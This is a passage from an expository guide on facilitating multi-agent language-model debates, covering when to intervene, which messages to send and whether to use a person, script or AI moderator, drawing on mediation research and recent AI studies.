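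For agents, intervening at the midpoint looks like the weaker of the two ideas. A language model has no deadline unless its instructions mention one, so there is little reason to expect it to become more open halfway through. The advantage of giving advice during the discussion may not fully carry over to agents either. Fisher's groups used that advice more because they valued it more, and a model trained to follow instructions may not need to be convinced of its value. An operator can easily check this by putting the same sentence ("compare the evidence before stating a preference") in the opening instructions for one batch of exchanges and after the first round for another.

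### Early and late mediation

Court mediation offers evidence on timing over months rather than minutes. *Court-Connected Mediation in General Civil Cases* (Wissler, 2002) analysed programmes in nine Ohio courts. Cases were more likely to settle if mediation took place sooner after filing, but the correlation was only −0.088, or a difference of about nine percentage points in the settlement rate by Wissler's rule of thumb. Settlement was unrelated to how far the two sides had got with discovery, the formal exchange of evidence before a trial.

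In four courts, cases settled more often when the trial was over three months away, but in two others, they did so when it was less than three months away. Other studies that Wissler reviewed also had mixed findings on whether discovery matters.

The state of the dispute may be a better guide than the time elapsed. The gap between the parties' opening positions had by far the strongest link with settlement (−0.334), although the mediators rated this gap after the session, so the outcome may have influenced their ratings. Cases were also slightly less likely to settle while a motion to dismiss or for summary judgment was pending, plausibly because a party has little reason to compromise when a ruling might soon decide the case in its favour. Similarly, if someone is already looking for the notice letter in the contract dispute, the facilitator should probably wait for it before pressing the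 agents to resolve the point.

### When people and models would step in

Researchers have also compared the moments that people and language models choose. Tsirmpas, Korre and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *To Facilitate or Not to Facilitate*, found three definitions of a necessary intervention in earlier work:

- **Escalation:** the facilitator should step in at the point where the discussion would otherwise derail. Researchers usually look for the moment when participants asked for arbitration, which leaves out every case where a good intervention prevented the trouble.
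- **Professional practice:** an intervention belongs wherever a professional facilitator would have spoken. This is easy to record but includes remarks such as "Thank you, Joe."
- **Human judgement:** an intervention belongs where observers agree that it is needed. This comes closest to what an operator wants to know, but observers often disagree.

Using the third definition, they took six-comment excerpts from online forums, debates, radio programmes and public consultations and showed them to ten experts in computational social science. The experts, who had practised classifying facilitators' tactics beforehand, judged whether each excerpt called for encouragement, correction or nothing. Removing the excerpts they flagged as malformed left 721 of the original 1,224.

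Most of the experts chose not to intervene in a large majority of cases, and they were more certain about staying out than about stepping in. Six open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and OLMo families chose to intervene much more often, usually to offer encouragement. In 36 excerpts, no expert agreed with the models' majority view. In the five clearest of these, people were telling stories or exchanging views about their lives without arguing. Changing the prompt, including two versions that warned against intervening too much, left the models' judgements broadly the same.

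A second test used the professional definition. A model read a comment and up to three earlier ones, then predicted whether a facilitator would speak next. Tsirmpas and colleagues compared the same six language models with ModernBERT, a much smaller model they trained for this task. On disputes between Wikipedia editors, ModernBERT correctly predicted 72% of the facilitators' comments, and 41% of its predictions that a facilitator would speak were correct. For the language models that gave a usable mixture of answers, at most 29% of such predictions were correct. The other language models predicted that a facilitator would speak almost every time, and on some of the other datasets several hardly ever predicted it.

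The classifier was more consistent across the five datasets, but still weak. A language model that output "yes" for nearly everything scored slightly higher on four of the five by F1, a standard measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. All six language models were fairly small and compressed, so the largest current models might perform better.

### Why another study favoured the AI

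The AI comes out ahead in *Can LLMs Mediate Synchronous Dispute Dialogues?* (Hale, Kim and colleagues, 2026). The study used recorded role-plays in which a buyer and a seller argue about a basketball jersey. GPT-4 read each dispute one exchange at a time and rated the need for a mediator from 1 to 10. Its ratings averaged 5.5 for disputes that ended in deadlock and 3.2 for those that the parties resolved, so they reflected a real difference between the disputes.

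Online workers with no mediation background went through recorded disputes and chose when to step in and what to write. A separate group of 106 people each compared one of these interventions with GPT-4's, without knowing which was which. Judging the whole intervention, including the message, they preferred GPT-4's by 71 to 35. Their ratings of timing alone were closer, at 7.7 out of 10 for GPT-4 and 7.0 for the novices.

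The two studies can both be right, because they measured different things:

| | Tsirmpas and colleagues | Hale and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Discussions | Random excerpts, most of which the experts would have left alone | 20 disputes in which both the AI and a novice had chosen to step in |
| Human comparison | Ten experts with practice in facilitators' tactics | Online workers new to mediation |
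| Measure of success | Similarity to the experts' choices | Approval from 106 observers |
| Effect of stepping in too often | Counts against the model | Invisible |

The last row matters most because Hale and colleagues left out every dispute in which either side had stayed silent. The comparison therefore wouldn't have penalised a model that interrupted every dispute. Their result suggests that a model can pick a reasonable moment to step into a heated dispute that needs help, but it doesn't show that the model can recognise when a discussion doesn't need help.

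Observers' approval of an intervention also doesn't show that it improves the outcome. In a second study, Hale and colleagues put human novices into 98 live disputes as mediators. The parties settled 81% of the disputes in which the mediator spoke and 77% of those in which the mediator stayed silent, a difference that was not statistically significant. Afterwards, GPT-4o marked where it would have intervened in the same conversations. Deadlock occurred in 11% of disputes where the novice's timing was closer to the model's and 29% where it was further away, but this link was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.08). No AI mediated a live dispute in either study.

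### The break-even chance of trouble

Whether an eager facilitator does more good than a cautious one depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Let *p* be the chance that the exchange is in trouble. If it is, an intervention brings an average gain of *B*. If it isn't, the intervention does an average harm of *C*. Stepping in pays when the expected gain exceeds the expected harm:

*pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*, which rearranges to *p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

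If *B* is 10 and *C* is 2, the threshold is 2/12, or about 17%. Above that, the facilitator should step in even when the exchange is probably fine. If a needless message does as much harm as a useful one does good, the threshold rises to 50%. The facilitator's own time reduces *B* and adds to *C*.

For an alarm, *p* is the share of alarms that are correct. The trained classifier's *p* on Wikipedia disputes was 0.407, so acting on its alarms is worthwhile only if *C* is less than about 0.69 times *B* (0.407/0.593). If *B* is 10 and *C* is 2, each alarm would bring an average gain of about 2.9. For the drift detector described earlier, with 15% of its alarms correct, *C* would have to be less than about 0.18 times *B*, so acting on its alarms in the same example would bring a small average loss.

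The classifier adds less than this suggests. Judging from its published scores, a facilitator's comment came next about a third of the time in the Wikipedia test. Someone who intervened after every comment would therefore be correct by the test's standard about a third of the time, and would break even if *C* were roughly half of *B*. Making the classifier more cautious doesn't help much either. When Tsirmpas and colleagues raised its alarm threshold, it missed many more cases, while the share of correct alarms barely changed.

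A more basic problem with using 0.407 in the formula is that the classifier predicts when a facilitator would speak, while the formula requires the chance that the group is in trouble. The two are especially weakly related in the Wikipedia data, because Tsirmpas and colleagues counted a comment as facilitation if it asked a question, coordinated edits, clarified something, suggested a compromise or gave context, whoever wrote it. Many such comments are ordinary conversation, so the share of alarms that coincide with real trouble is probably lower than 41%, which would make the 0.69 limit too optimistic.

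Operators can estimate the gain and the harm for their own agents, as Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) did in *The Intervention Paradox* for agents working alone. The paper defines the recovery rate, *r*, as the share of failing runs that an intervention rescues, and the disruption rate, *d*, as the share of successful runs that it ruins. Stepping in raises the success rate only if the failure rate is above *d* / (*r* + *d*), which is the same rule with *r* as the gain and *d* as the harm.

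In one set of experiments, a small critic model monitored each agent and intervened when it estimated the chance of failure at above 60%. It either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or kept the action and added a warning. The critic ranked a failing run as riskier than a successful one about 94% of the time. Yet on questions that required several steps of research, its interventions cut the success rate of one agent model, MiniMax-M2.1, from 64% to between 35% and 39%. Qwen-3-8B fell from 57% to between 50% and 55%, while GLM-4.7 lost at most about four points.

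Interventions did help on a simulation of household tasks, where Qwen-3-8B failed 89% of the time in a 50-task pilot. With *r* at about 12% and *d* at about 56%, the threshold was 82%, and the formula predicts a gain of about 4.5 percentage points (0.89 × 12 − 0.11 × 56). The best version gained 4.7 points in the pilot, and the best gain on the full set of 202 tasks was 2.8 points. Some of the 56% is probably luck, because an agent that succeeds one time in ten would often fail a second attempt without any intervention.

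Much of the harm came from intervening too early. In nearly all the ruined runs, there was an intervention in the agent's first two steps, when it was about to succeed without help. The agent would drop a correct answer and start an unnecessary search, which set off more interventions. With Qwen-3-8B on the research questions, a crude rule that allowed interventions only after step five scored 53%, and the critic at its best setting scored 54%. Both did worse than leaving the agent alone, which scored 57%.

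Vasudev and colleagues recommend running a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks and not intervening in the first two steps. A debate differs from a single agent's run, so an operator should measure *r* and *d* separately for each group of agents. Even an accurate alarm may not be enough, since in their results the same critic did almost no harm to one model and severe harm to another.

### Checkpoints, triggers, interruptions and silence

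The simplest design for agents is a fixed checkpoint. *Ethics Training Agents* (2026) describes a facilitator agent for group discussions about ethics that summarises the ideas at the end of each phase and moves to the closing phase once nine minutes have passed. This design does not rely on detecting problems, so it cannot raise false alarms. But the facilitator speaks even when the discussion is going well, and it misses problems that arise between checkpoints.

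In a debate, a good time for a checkpoint is after the agents have written their private first answers and before they read each other's, since errors in the debates described earlier peaked just after that point. This is consistent with the advice against early interventions, because the facilitator can simply read the answers. The facilitator might hold back an empty reply, or one that cites a clause that isn't in the contract, and otherwise let the debate continue without comment.

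A trigger starts an intervention when some condition is met. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), a model reads the latest messages of a three-person discussion and scores from 0 to 100 how helpful each of three interventions would be at that moment: a summary, a nudge to quiet or off-topic members, and a devil's advocate. The model is instructed to score a summary lower if the discussion has just started or if there has been a recent summary, for example in the last five messages. A waiting period like this is a simple way to limit how often a model intervenes.

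A mediator's speed is easy to measure but is a poor target. *ProMediate* (2025), a test of AI mediators in negotiations, counts the turns between a drop in agreement and the mediator's next message, reasoning that prompt mediators are often more effective. *SoCRATES* (Yun, Park and colleagues, 2026) used a similar measure in a larger test and found that promptness did little by itself. Eight models each mediated 600 simulated disputes between AI agents, choosing at each turn whether to speak or stay silent. The study scored each mediator's timeliness from 0 to 100 by how soon it spoke after agreement fell. It also measured how much of the gap to full agreement the mediator closed, compared with the same dispute without a mediator.

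| Mediator | Timeliness | Gap to agreement closed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 79.9 | 34.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 80.9 | 33.0% |
| Solar-Pro-3 | 84.6 | 19.9% |
| Qwen3-30B | 84.6 | 15.7% |

The two mediators that stepped in most promptly were among the least successful. They spoke too often, and each message achieved less. A mediator that speaks every turn gets a perfect timeliness score, so the measure rewards the over-eagerness that Tsirmpas and colleagues found.

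The best moment to intervene also depended on what made the dispute difficult. When the parties were stubborn or emotional, interventions worked best early, before positions hardened. When there were three parties or a long history, interventions worked better towards the end, when a summary could bring together the points already made. A trigger that works for one kind of exchange may therefore be badly timed for another. Success here was measured by agreement, and earlier sections showed that parties can agree on a wrong answer, so these timings suit negotiation better than questions of fact.

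An interruption can also come in the middle of a message, rather than between messages. In *Interruptible Multi-Agent Debate* (Kimura, Fukuda and colleagues, 2026), the program reveals a speaker's message one sentence at a time. After each sentence, the other agents choose to listen or interrupt and rate their urgency from 0 to 9. The interrupting agent with the highest rating takes over, and the program deletes the rest of the original message before anyone reads it. This makes a mistaken premise in the first sentence less likely to become a long, persuasive argument.

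They tested this with three copies of Llama-3.1-8B on 1,000 exam questions, using stored first answers so every debate began with a known split. The comparison designs revealed whole messages, in either a fixed speaking order or one set by urgency.

| Correct agents at the start | Fixed order | Order by urgency | Interruptions allowed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One of three | 37.2% | 43.7% | 49.5% |
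| Two of three | 68.7% | 73.8% | 79.2% |

Interruptions added five to six points in each case. About half of the total improvement over the fixed order came from letting the most urgent agent speak next, which is simpler to build than interruptions. The fixed order was a weak baseline because a mistaken agent always spoke first. In the second row, two of the three agents began with the right answer, so a vote without any debate would have scored 100%. Even the best design lost about a fifth of those correct majorities.

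Interruptions worked best early in a debate. In the first 200 or so tokens of a 500-token debate, correct agents that interrupted were usually more successful at changing minds than mistaken ones, but between 300 and 349 tokens the mistaken agents were more successful. The agents made these interruptions themselves, but a human facilitator could use the same mechanism to stop a message after a bad sentence. The evidence comes from one small model on one set of questions, so the 200-token cut-off may not hold generally.

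The opposite approach is for the facilitator to stay silent unless it has a reason to speak. *The Virtual Roundtable* (Dorn, Khan and Mumford, 2026) describes a brainstorming system built at Meta in which a facilitator agent checks figures such as each participant's share of the discussion after every comment. By default it does nothing. When it steps in, it sends guidance only to the agents concerned. The guidance stays in their instructions, marked with its age, until they report having acted on it. The facilitator can see which guidance is still open, so it doesn't send the same guidance twice.

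Dorn and colleagues aimed to show that the system was feasible and to study longer discussions, so their work doesn't establish that silence was the right default. But that default does fit the other evidence, in which the experts mostly stayed out, the most talkative AI mediators did badly, and needless early corrections ruined runs that were going well.

In the contract debate, the facilitator could reasonably hold one checkpoint before the agents read the first answers, then stay silent unless one of a few narrow triggers occurs. B's unanswered objection could be one trigger. The facilitator would give A and C a full round to reply and speak only if they still hadn't. The facilitator would interrupt a round only for material that could do damage as soon as the other agents read it, such as a cheat or an invented clause.

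### What rewinding changes

If the facilitator of a human group waits to step in, the damage may be permanent. An operator of AI agents can let the next round run, see whether A and C answer B, and, if they don't, return to the saved point and add the reminder there. Waiting then wastes only one round of computation. This removes much of the tension that Wageman and colleagues describe between acting early and learning more first.

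Rewinding also reduces the harm from a mistaken intervention. If the operator notices and reverses half of the harmful messages in the earlier example, *C* falls from 2 to 1 and the threshold drops from 17% to 1/11, or about 9%. This works only if the operator can tell that a message did harm, which is difficult on a question with no known answer. An operator who judges poorly would also reverse some helpful messages.

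Undoing a step can itself do harm. In the experiments by Vasudev and colleagues, taking back MiniMax-M2.1's last action lowered its success rate almost as much as adding a warning did, because the action was often right. An operator should therefore keep the original exchange and run the changed one beside it. Choosing between finished runs also has more potential than stepping in midway. On the research questions, a perfect choice between two completed runs would have raised success by 7 to 11 percentage points, while perfect predictions of which runs would fail would have let the critic raise it by 4 to 8. Both gains would be smaller with real judges.

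Some problems have no good moment for an intervention. Wageman and colleagues recommend relaunching a team when its basic design is at fault, because coaching rarely fixes it. Relaunching a human team means changing its membership and perhaps waiting for the start of a financial year, whereas relaunching a group of agents takes minutes. If the question is ambiguous, as it was in the ransomware panels described earlier, the operator should correct it and start again from the private answers.

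Rewinding can't recall a message that has left the system. If an agent can send the supplier a cancellation notice, the program should have a fixed checkpoint before the notice goes out, even if the facilitator hasn't intervened until then.

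## Choosing what to say, and to which agent

A facilitator who decides to intervene must also decide how much of the agents' work to take over. The table lists the main interventions by how much control over the outcome each takes from the agents, from least to most. The examples come from the contract debate, where A and C are still outvoting B.

| Intervention | Example | Main risk with agents |
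| --- | --- | --- |
| Ask a question | "Does the contract say how a buyer must cancel?" | Agents take it as a hint |
| Restate a point | "B's objection is that nobody gave written notice." | The point gains weight because the facilitator repeated it |
| Request missing evidence | "Quote the clause on notice, or say you found none." | An agent invents a quotation |
| Summarise | List the reasons on each side | The summary drops a critical fact |
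| Reopen a minority view | "A and C, please answer B before voting." | A correct majority gives way |
| Supply a fact | Attach an email that was missing from the file | Every agent inherits any mistake in it |
| Propose an answer | "The company probably can't cancel." | Agents adopt it without checking |
| Rewind | Go back to before A cited a clause that doesn't exist | Good arguments made since then disappear |
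| Stop | End the exchange and hand the case to a person | A correction in the next round never arrives |

The first five are process interventions, the next two are content interventions, and the last two act on the exchange itself. They are ordered by influence rather than effort, since rewinding agents takes little effort but overrides more of their work than a question does.

Saying nothing is lighter still, but language models seem to do it poorly. Tsirmpas and colleagues found that in the excerpts where models and experts disagreed most, the models often read meaning into remarks with almost no content, such as "Thank you" or a moderator's comments to manage turns.

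Models do better at choosing a type of intervention once a dispute needs one. In *Robots in the Middle* (2024), evaluators preferred the model's choice in 22 disputes and the person's in 19, with no preference in nine. The evaluators were not expert mediators, and the models tended to choose options near the top of the list. Operators should therefore shuffle a list like the one above before giving it to a model.

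### What mediators' techniques did in Maryland

In two studies in Maryland courts, observers recorded what mediators said in real mediations, and researchers compared this with what happened to the parties. The first study, *What Works in District Court Day of Trial Mediation* (Administrative Office of the Courts, 2016), covered 116 cases, mostly small claims and landlord-tenant disputes, with 269 participants. Participants answered questions before and just after the session. Researchers reached 114 of the participants again an average of 4.3 months later, and checked the court records after a year.

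The researchers sorted the mediators' statements into three groups. "Eliciting" meant asking the parties for solutions, summarising them and asking how they would work. "Reflecting" meant putting the parties' emotions and underlying interests into words. "Offering" meant giving opinions and proposing solutions. The researchers also measured the share of the session spent in caucus, which averaged 8% and reached 71%.

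| Technique | Straight after the session | Months later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Eliciting | More agreements; parties felt better understood and less controlled by the mediator | More parties had changed their approach to conflict; fewer cases returned to court for enforcement |
| Reflecting | More parties said that the other side had taken responsibility; parties felt more able to make a difference | No detectable effect |
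| Offering | No detectable effect | Parties were less satisfied with the outcome and less likely to have changed their approach |
| More time in caucus | Parties felt more controlled, more powerless and less satisfied; no detectable effect on agreement | Parties had less collaborative attitudes; more cases returned to court for enforcement |

Some of these effects look large, but the estimates are imprecise. A one-unit rise in a mediator's eliciting score, which on the usual scaling is about one standard deviation, multiplied the odds of agreement by about 3.4 (95% range about 1.3 to 8.6) and cut the odds of a return to court by about two-thirds. Spending another 10% of the session in caucus raised the odds of a return by about 80%.

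The researchers also tested four techniques on 18 outcomes, which gives 72 possible effects. Chance alone would make three or four of these look significant. Fifteen did, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, though it could account for some of the individual results.

The second study, the Maryland Judiciary's *Effectiveness of Mediator Strategies in Custody Mediation*, observed 135 child custody cases with 270 participants. Eliciting was again associated with more agreements. Reflecting left parents more able to work together, immediately and six months later, but was associated with fewer agreements. "Telling", which included sharing opinions and offering solutions, had no detectable effect on any outcome, whereas offering had shown long-term harm in small claims cases. "Directing", which included enforcing guidelines and advocating one side's ideas, was associated with more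 adversarial court motions over the following year.

Parents who spent more time in caucus were more likely to say that the mediator respected them and didn't take sides, but they also became more hopeless about the dispute and less confident that they could work with the other parent. Asking participants whether they liked an intervention can therefore give the wrong idea of what it did.

### Why no technique works every time

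*Report of the Task Force on Research on Mediator Techniques* (Wissler, 2017), a wider review for an American Bar Association task force, compared 47 studies of mediation and similar processes. None of the seven categories of technique had consistent effects on settlement, on the parties' views and relationships, or on their lawyers' views. For most combinations of technique and outcome, at least as many studies found no effect as found an effect.

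Eliciting had the best results, since it generally increased settlement and no study reported a negative effect. Offering recommendations or opinions either increased settlement or made no difference, but it had both positive and negative effects on the parties' views. Caucuses during mediation generally increased settlement in labour disputes and had no effect on it elsewhere. Caucuses before mediation helped when the mediator used them to build trust, but not when the mediator used them to push settlement proposals. The review's findings on enforcement actions closely match the Maryland small-claims results, so the review is probably not independent support for those results.

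Part of the difficulty is that mediators choose a technique to suit the dispute. If mediations with caucuses (private meetings) settle less often, the caucuses may have done harm, or mediators may have called them because the parties were already hostile. The Maryland researchers adjusted for the parties' attitudes, behaviour and earlier police involvement, but only for what they had measured. Similarly, one study in the review found fewer settlements when mediators applied more pressure, and its researchers thought stubborn parties had caused both.

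Whether a mediation style looks helpful or harmful also depends on what it is compared with. In two studies of civil cases, a "pressing" style produced fewer settlements than an "evaluative" style but more than a "neutral" one. Researchers also give the same name to different sets of actions, and a technique's effect may depend on how and when the mediator uses it. A controlled experiment would remove many of these problems, but a mediator can't mediate properly while following a script regardless of what the parties say.

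Most of these obstacles are smaller with agents. An operator can assign messages at random and send different ones to copies of the same exchange. Advice on intervening with agents could therefore eventually rest on better evidence than advice for mediators does, at least on questions with known answers.

Some of the findings about people are also less relevant to agents. Eliciting may work partly because people keep to solutions they thought of themselves, and agents don't have to live with the settlement. *Meeting Facilitation* (Miranda and Bostrom, 1999) found that process facilitation improved how meetings ran and content facilitation made it worse. Better-run meetings left people much more satisfied but did not improve the quality of what the groups produced. Satisfaction is a good enough reason to prefer process interventions with people, but the main reason to prefer them with agents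 is that the agents' agreement stops being evidence for an answer if the facilitator supplies it.

### What people say in private

The case for private meetings, or caucuses, is that people will tell a mediator things they won't say in front of an opponent. *The Role of Caucusing in Community Mediation* (Welton, Pruitt and McGillicuddy, 1988) tested this at 51 hearings in western New York, on disputes between neighbours, relatives, former partners and others. Two observers classified what everyone said. Mediators called caucuses in 32 of the 49 hearings with usable recordings, and 27 of these had complete data on the disputants.

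| Share of disputants' statements | Joint session | Caucus |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gave information | 47.8% | 54.6% |
| Offered a new proposal | 3.2% | 5.6% |
| Asked a hostile question | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| Praised themselves | 3.2% | 6.7% |
| Criticised the other side's character | 1.0% | 2.0% |

People were more forthcoming and less openly hostile in caucus, but they also used the opponent's absence to promote themselves. Welton and colleagues suspected that many of these statements were not fully truthful, but could not check. Mediators praised both sides' positions about equally in joint sessions, while in caucus they favoured the person who had brought the complaint, whichever side was in the room (*p* < 0.06).

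Mediators also called caucuses in the harder cases. In the first third of those hearings, new proposals made up 1.3% of disputants' statements, compared with 5.4% in hearings that never had a caucus. The same selection problem makes the Maryland caucus results hard to interpret. It affects Welton's table less, because the table compares joint and private sessions within the same hearings.

### Changing what agents read

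A facilitator of agents can change the messages that agents read, as well as add new ones. In 2024, Estornell and Liu, in *Multi-LLM Debate*, proposed three ways to do this between rounds:

- **Diversity pruning** passes on only the responses that differ most from one another, so that five copies of one argument don't crowd out a sixth.
- **Quality pruning** passes on only the responses most relevant to the question.
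- **Misconception refutation** has a model list the errors in a response, refute them and make the smallest changes needed to correct it.

The first resembles reopening a minority view. The third is a content intervention, and a heavy one, because it rewrites what an agent said.

Their theory explains why similar agents echo a majority. An agent reads each message as evidence about which interpretation of the question is right. If several messages favour the same interpretation, their effects multiply:

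odds after reading = odds before reading × *r*^*m*

Here the odds are those of the majority's interpretation against the alternative, *m* is the number of similar messages, and *r* is how many times likelier each message would be if the majority's interpretation were right. Suppose the majority is wrong, and an agent starts out thinking the correct interpretation is four times as likely as the majority's, so the odds are 0.25. If *r* is 2, one mistaken message raises the odds to 0.5, two raise them to 1, and three raise them to 2, so the agent now favours the wrong interpretation.

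The multiplication would be reasonable if the messages came from independent experts. When copies of one model repeat a shared misconception, the second and third messages add almost no information, but the agent still counts them in full.

Estornell and Liu tested the three interventions together in ten-round debates among six agents. The table shows accuracy in an ordinary debate, then with the interventions.

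| Agents | MMLU (exam questions) | TruthfulQA (open questions) | Arithmetic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Six GPT-3.5 | 74% → 79% | 63% → 69% | 88% → 93% |
| Six Llama-3 8B | 70% → 75% | 55% → 55% | 33% → 48% |
| Six Mistral 7B | 65% → 66% | 51% → 53% | 19% → 18% |
| Three GPT-3.5, three Mistral 7B | 69% → 72% | 52% → 56% | 56% → 68% |

Most of the gains were modest, and some interventions made debates worse when used alone. Estornell and Liu expected this because they had designed the three to complement one another. For example, diversity pruning could keep a response that is unusual only because it is nonsense, and quality pruning might then remove it. A facilitator who adopts just one of the three should test it first.

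These models are old, and the work is mainly useful for its explanation. It fits what Batra and colleagues later found about the pull of the first majority and what Okawa found about biases that copies of one model share.

Making agents harder to influence can also stop them from correcting mistakes. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) tested an intervention that favoured no particular answer and found that it suppressed both good and bad changes of mind. The same risk applies to messages such as "don't change your answer without a strong reason", which sound neutral but protect whatever the agents already think.

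Requests for missing evidence have a clearer rationale, because agents often fail to share what only one of them knows. *Assessing Collective Reasoning in Multi-Agent LLMs via Hidden Profile Tasks* (2025) used problems in which a group can find the best option only by pooling facts that different members hold. Accuracy was 30.1% when the facts were spread among the agents and 80.7% with complete information. The gap is the most that a good request could improve accuracy, and the improvement in practice may be smaller.

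### Private queries

A facilitator can hold the equivalent of a caucus by privately querying a temporary copy of one agent. Unlike a human caucus, this can't interrupt a productive discussion, and it becomes an intervention only if the facilitator acts on the reply.

An agent queried in private can still be influenced by the group. A disputant in caucus can speak without the opponent listening, but a copied agent that keeps the full transcript still reads the other agents' arguments. To find out what it would answer without those arguments, the operator has to remove the other agents' messages.

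Even then, one different answer is weak evidence of suppressed dissent. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* had five agents answer 4,900 exam questions separately, then asked each agent again about 1,040 questions on which they disagreed. It did this in three separate conditions: with no information from the others, with only their answers, and with their answers and reasons. Even in the first condition, 37% of answers changed. A facilitator who asked once in private and got a new answer could easily mistake this instability for dissent the agent had been suppressing.

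A facilitator can learn more by comparing an agent's replies across conditions than from any single reply. If an agent changes its answer after seeing only the other agents' answers, it is probably following them. If it changes its answer only after seeing their reasons, the reasons probably persuaded it, though those reasons may still be wrong.

The wording should also stay the same across conditions. *When Expert Disagreement Hurts* (2026) is a useful template. It privately told a model that another assistant had given the opposite answer, and either described that assistant as a specialist, described it as having no special expertise, or gave no description. Every version opened with the same request to reconsider using only the excerpt supplied, and a control version mentioned no disagreement. To test an argument rather than the other assistant's reputation, a facilitator should leave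 out the description.

No experiment seems to have shown that private answers are more accurate than public ones, or that acting on them improves the result. In the closest evidence, the first-round answers that Ni and Zou read from inside agents were no more accurate than the ones the agents stated. For now, private queries are better for finding out why an agent changed its mind than for deciding which agent is right.

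### Letting a person choose between two answers

A facilitator may not know enough to judge the agents' arguments. *Position*, a paper presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2025, argues that people without expertise can still help. When agents disagree, a language model summarises the dispute as two options. A person picks one, and that choice steers the rest of the debate. According to the paper, this helps because intuition can stop agents with sound reasoning from being overwhelmed by the others.

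Whether this helps depends on what would happen without the person. A person who settles two-to-one splits like those He and colleagues studied would have to be right more than about 74% of the time to beat a simple vote. Someone who was right 65% of the time would make the system worse, despite doing much better than chance. The threshold is lower where majorities are less reliable, as on the commonsense questions in the same study.

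How the facilitator presents the choice probably matters too. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), hearing two AI sides argue made human judges more accurate, while advice from a single AI made them more confident but no more accurate. Showing the best argument for each option therefore seems better than having one model recommend an answer. Hiding the vote count would also be sensible, so that the person's choice adds independent information.

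The person can't choose well if the model that writes the summary leaves out the strongest objection or turns a three-way question into a two-way one. In the contract case, "cannot tell" may be the right answer, so "May the company cancel, yes or no?" is a bad question for a non-expert. "Does this email tell the supplier that the buyer is cancelling?" is better because the question is narrow, the person can read the email, and the agents still have to work out what follows from it.

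### Three messages for a split panel

Suppose the contract debate has reached the end of its second round. A's point about the delivery date has moved C from no to yes, and nobody has replied to B's objection about written notice. The facilitator could send a process message to all three:

> "No one has replied to the objection that the buyer gave no written notice. Please each quote any contract wording that requires notice, or say that you found none. Then answer the original question again with yes, no or cannot tell."

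In this message, the facilitator adds no facts and asks all three agents to do the same work. The main risk is that A and C will take it as a sign that B is right. Naming the objection but not the agent reduces this risk a little. The facilitator can also ask for a reply to A's point about the delivery date, so that the message doesn't single out one side. The agents should then answer separately. *The Hidden Strength of Disagreement* (Wu and Ito, 2025) similarly argues that agents should exchange information but make their own decisions. A script can check any quotation against the contract.

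Now suppose the facilitator finds an email that nobody had put in the file. A content message could read:

> "The attached email from the buyer to the supplier, dated 3 March, was missing from the file. Please take it into account, and say whether it meets any notice requirement in the contract."

The message could settle the dispute in one round, but if the email is a draft that nobody sent, all three agents will make the same mistake. A shorter version, "The buyer gave written notice on 3 March", would be worse because whether the email counts as notice is part of what the agents are supposed to work out. All three should get the document, because if only B received it, A and C would see B change its answer without being able to check why.

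The facilitator may also wonder whether C's change of mind was genuine. A private query to copies of C could read:

> "Using the contract and the correspondence, may the buyer cancel without penalty: yes, no or cannot tell? Quote the clause that matters most."

The operator puts this question to thirty copies of C. Ten see only C's own first answer, ten also see A's and B's first answers, and ten see A's and B's reasons as well. If two, three and nine copies in these groups answer "yes", C probably changed its mind because of A's argument about the delivery date, and its vote deserves some weight. If the counts are two, nine and nine, C seems to be following A's answer, although it also saw B's. Ten copies per group are enough to detect gaps this wide, but not to distinguish two from three.

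A facilitator who queries only C, or repeats the question until a convenient answer appears, could build a case for one side, so A and B should get the same test. Telling the group that "C privately doubts its answer" would be a content intervention based on a noisy measurement. The private replies also wouldn't answer B's objection, so the facilitator would still have to send the process message.

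## Choosing between a person, a script and an AI moderator

The process message about written notice could come from a person, a script that sends it whenever an objection goes unanswered, or a language model acting as moderator. Before choosing, an operator should ask whether any facilitator is likely to improve the result. In human groups, facilitators usually affect how a discussion runs more than what it decides.

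### Whether a facilitator helps at all

In June 2019, researchers divided 17 residents of Magdeburg, Germany, into three groups and asked each how to make the city centre better for pedestrians. Each group had three hours, the same briefing and the same forms. One group had no facilitator. In another, a professional facilitator moved people between individual work, small groups and full discussion. The third used "dynamic facilitation", in which each person speaks to the facilitator at length while the others listen.

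The group without a facilitator finished after an hour and three-quarters, left several topics open and rated its satisfaction with the outcome at 3.8 out of 5, compared with 4.9 and 4.8 in the facilitated groups. The group with dynamic facilitation had the fewest interruptions and reported the widest range of perspectives, but its participants also found it hardest to get their ideas in. Talking time was about equally uneven in all three groups. Each style was tested with only one group, so any of these differences could be due to the participants themselves.

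In the group without a facilitator, the woman taking notes used the printed form to keep the others on a topic until they had answered every question on it. This detail may be more useful for agents, because the form served part of a facilitator's function and a required answer format could do the same for them.

In *An Experiment Assessing Group Support System and Facilitator Effects on Meeting Outcomes*, Anson, Bostrom and Wynne (1995) had 48 groups plan a production strategy and then carry it out, with a human facilitator, meeting software, both or neither. Facilitators improved the discussions and made the groups more cohesive, but had no significant effect on performance. If the four conditions were equal in size, only 24 groups had a facilitator, so the experiment could have missed a modest gain. Still, the result matches Miranda and Bostrom's finding that better-run meetings did not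 produce better work. The gain in cohesion is of little use to AI agents, though it matters to people who will work together again.

Facilitation did affect opinions in groups of like-minded people. Lindell, Strandberg and colleagues (2018), in *Samtal om svenskan*, sorted 187 Finnish speakers by their attitude to the status of Swedish in Finland and had them talk for two hours with people who held similar views. Half the groups had a moderator and rules, such as giving reasons and staying open to other views. In the other half, a moderator was present but did not steer the discussion. The table shows the average change in attitude on a scale from 0 to 14, where a positive number means that views of Swedish became more favourable.

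| Starting attitude | Rules and active moderator | Free discussion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Against Swedish | +0.32 | −0.25 |
| For Swedish | −0.03 | +0.37 |

In free discussion, people moved towards their own side's extreme by 0.31 points on average. With rules and a moderator, they moved 0.16 points away from it. The difference was statistically significant but only about 3% of the scale. The test also did not account for people in the same group influencing one another, so the result probably looks more certain than it is. *Do discussions in like-minded groups necessarily lead to more extreme opinions?* (2019) reports the same pattern from a very similar experiment, possibly the same one.

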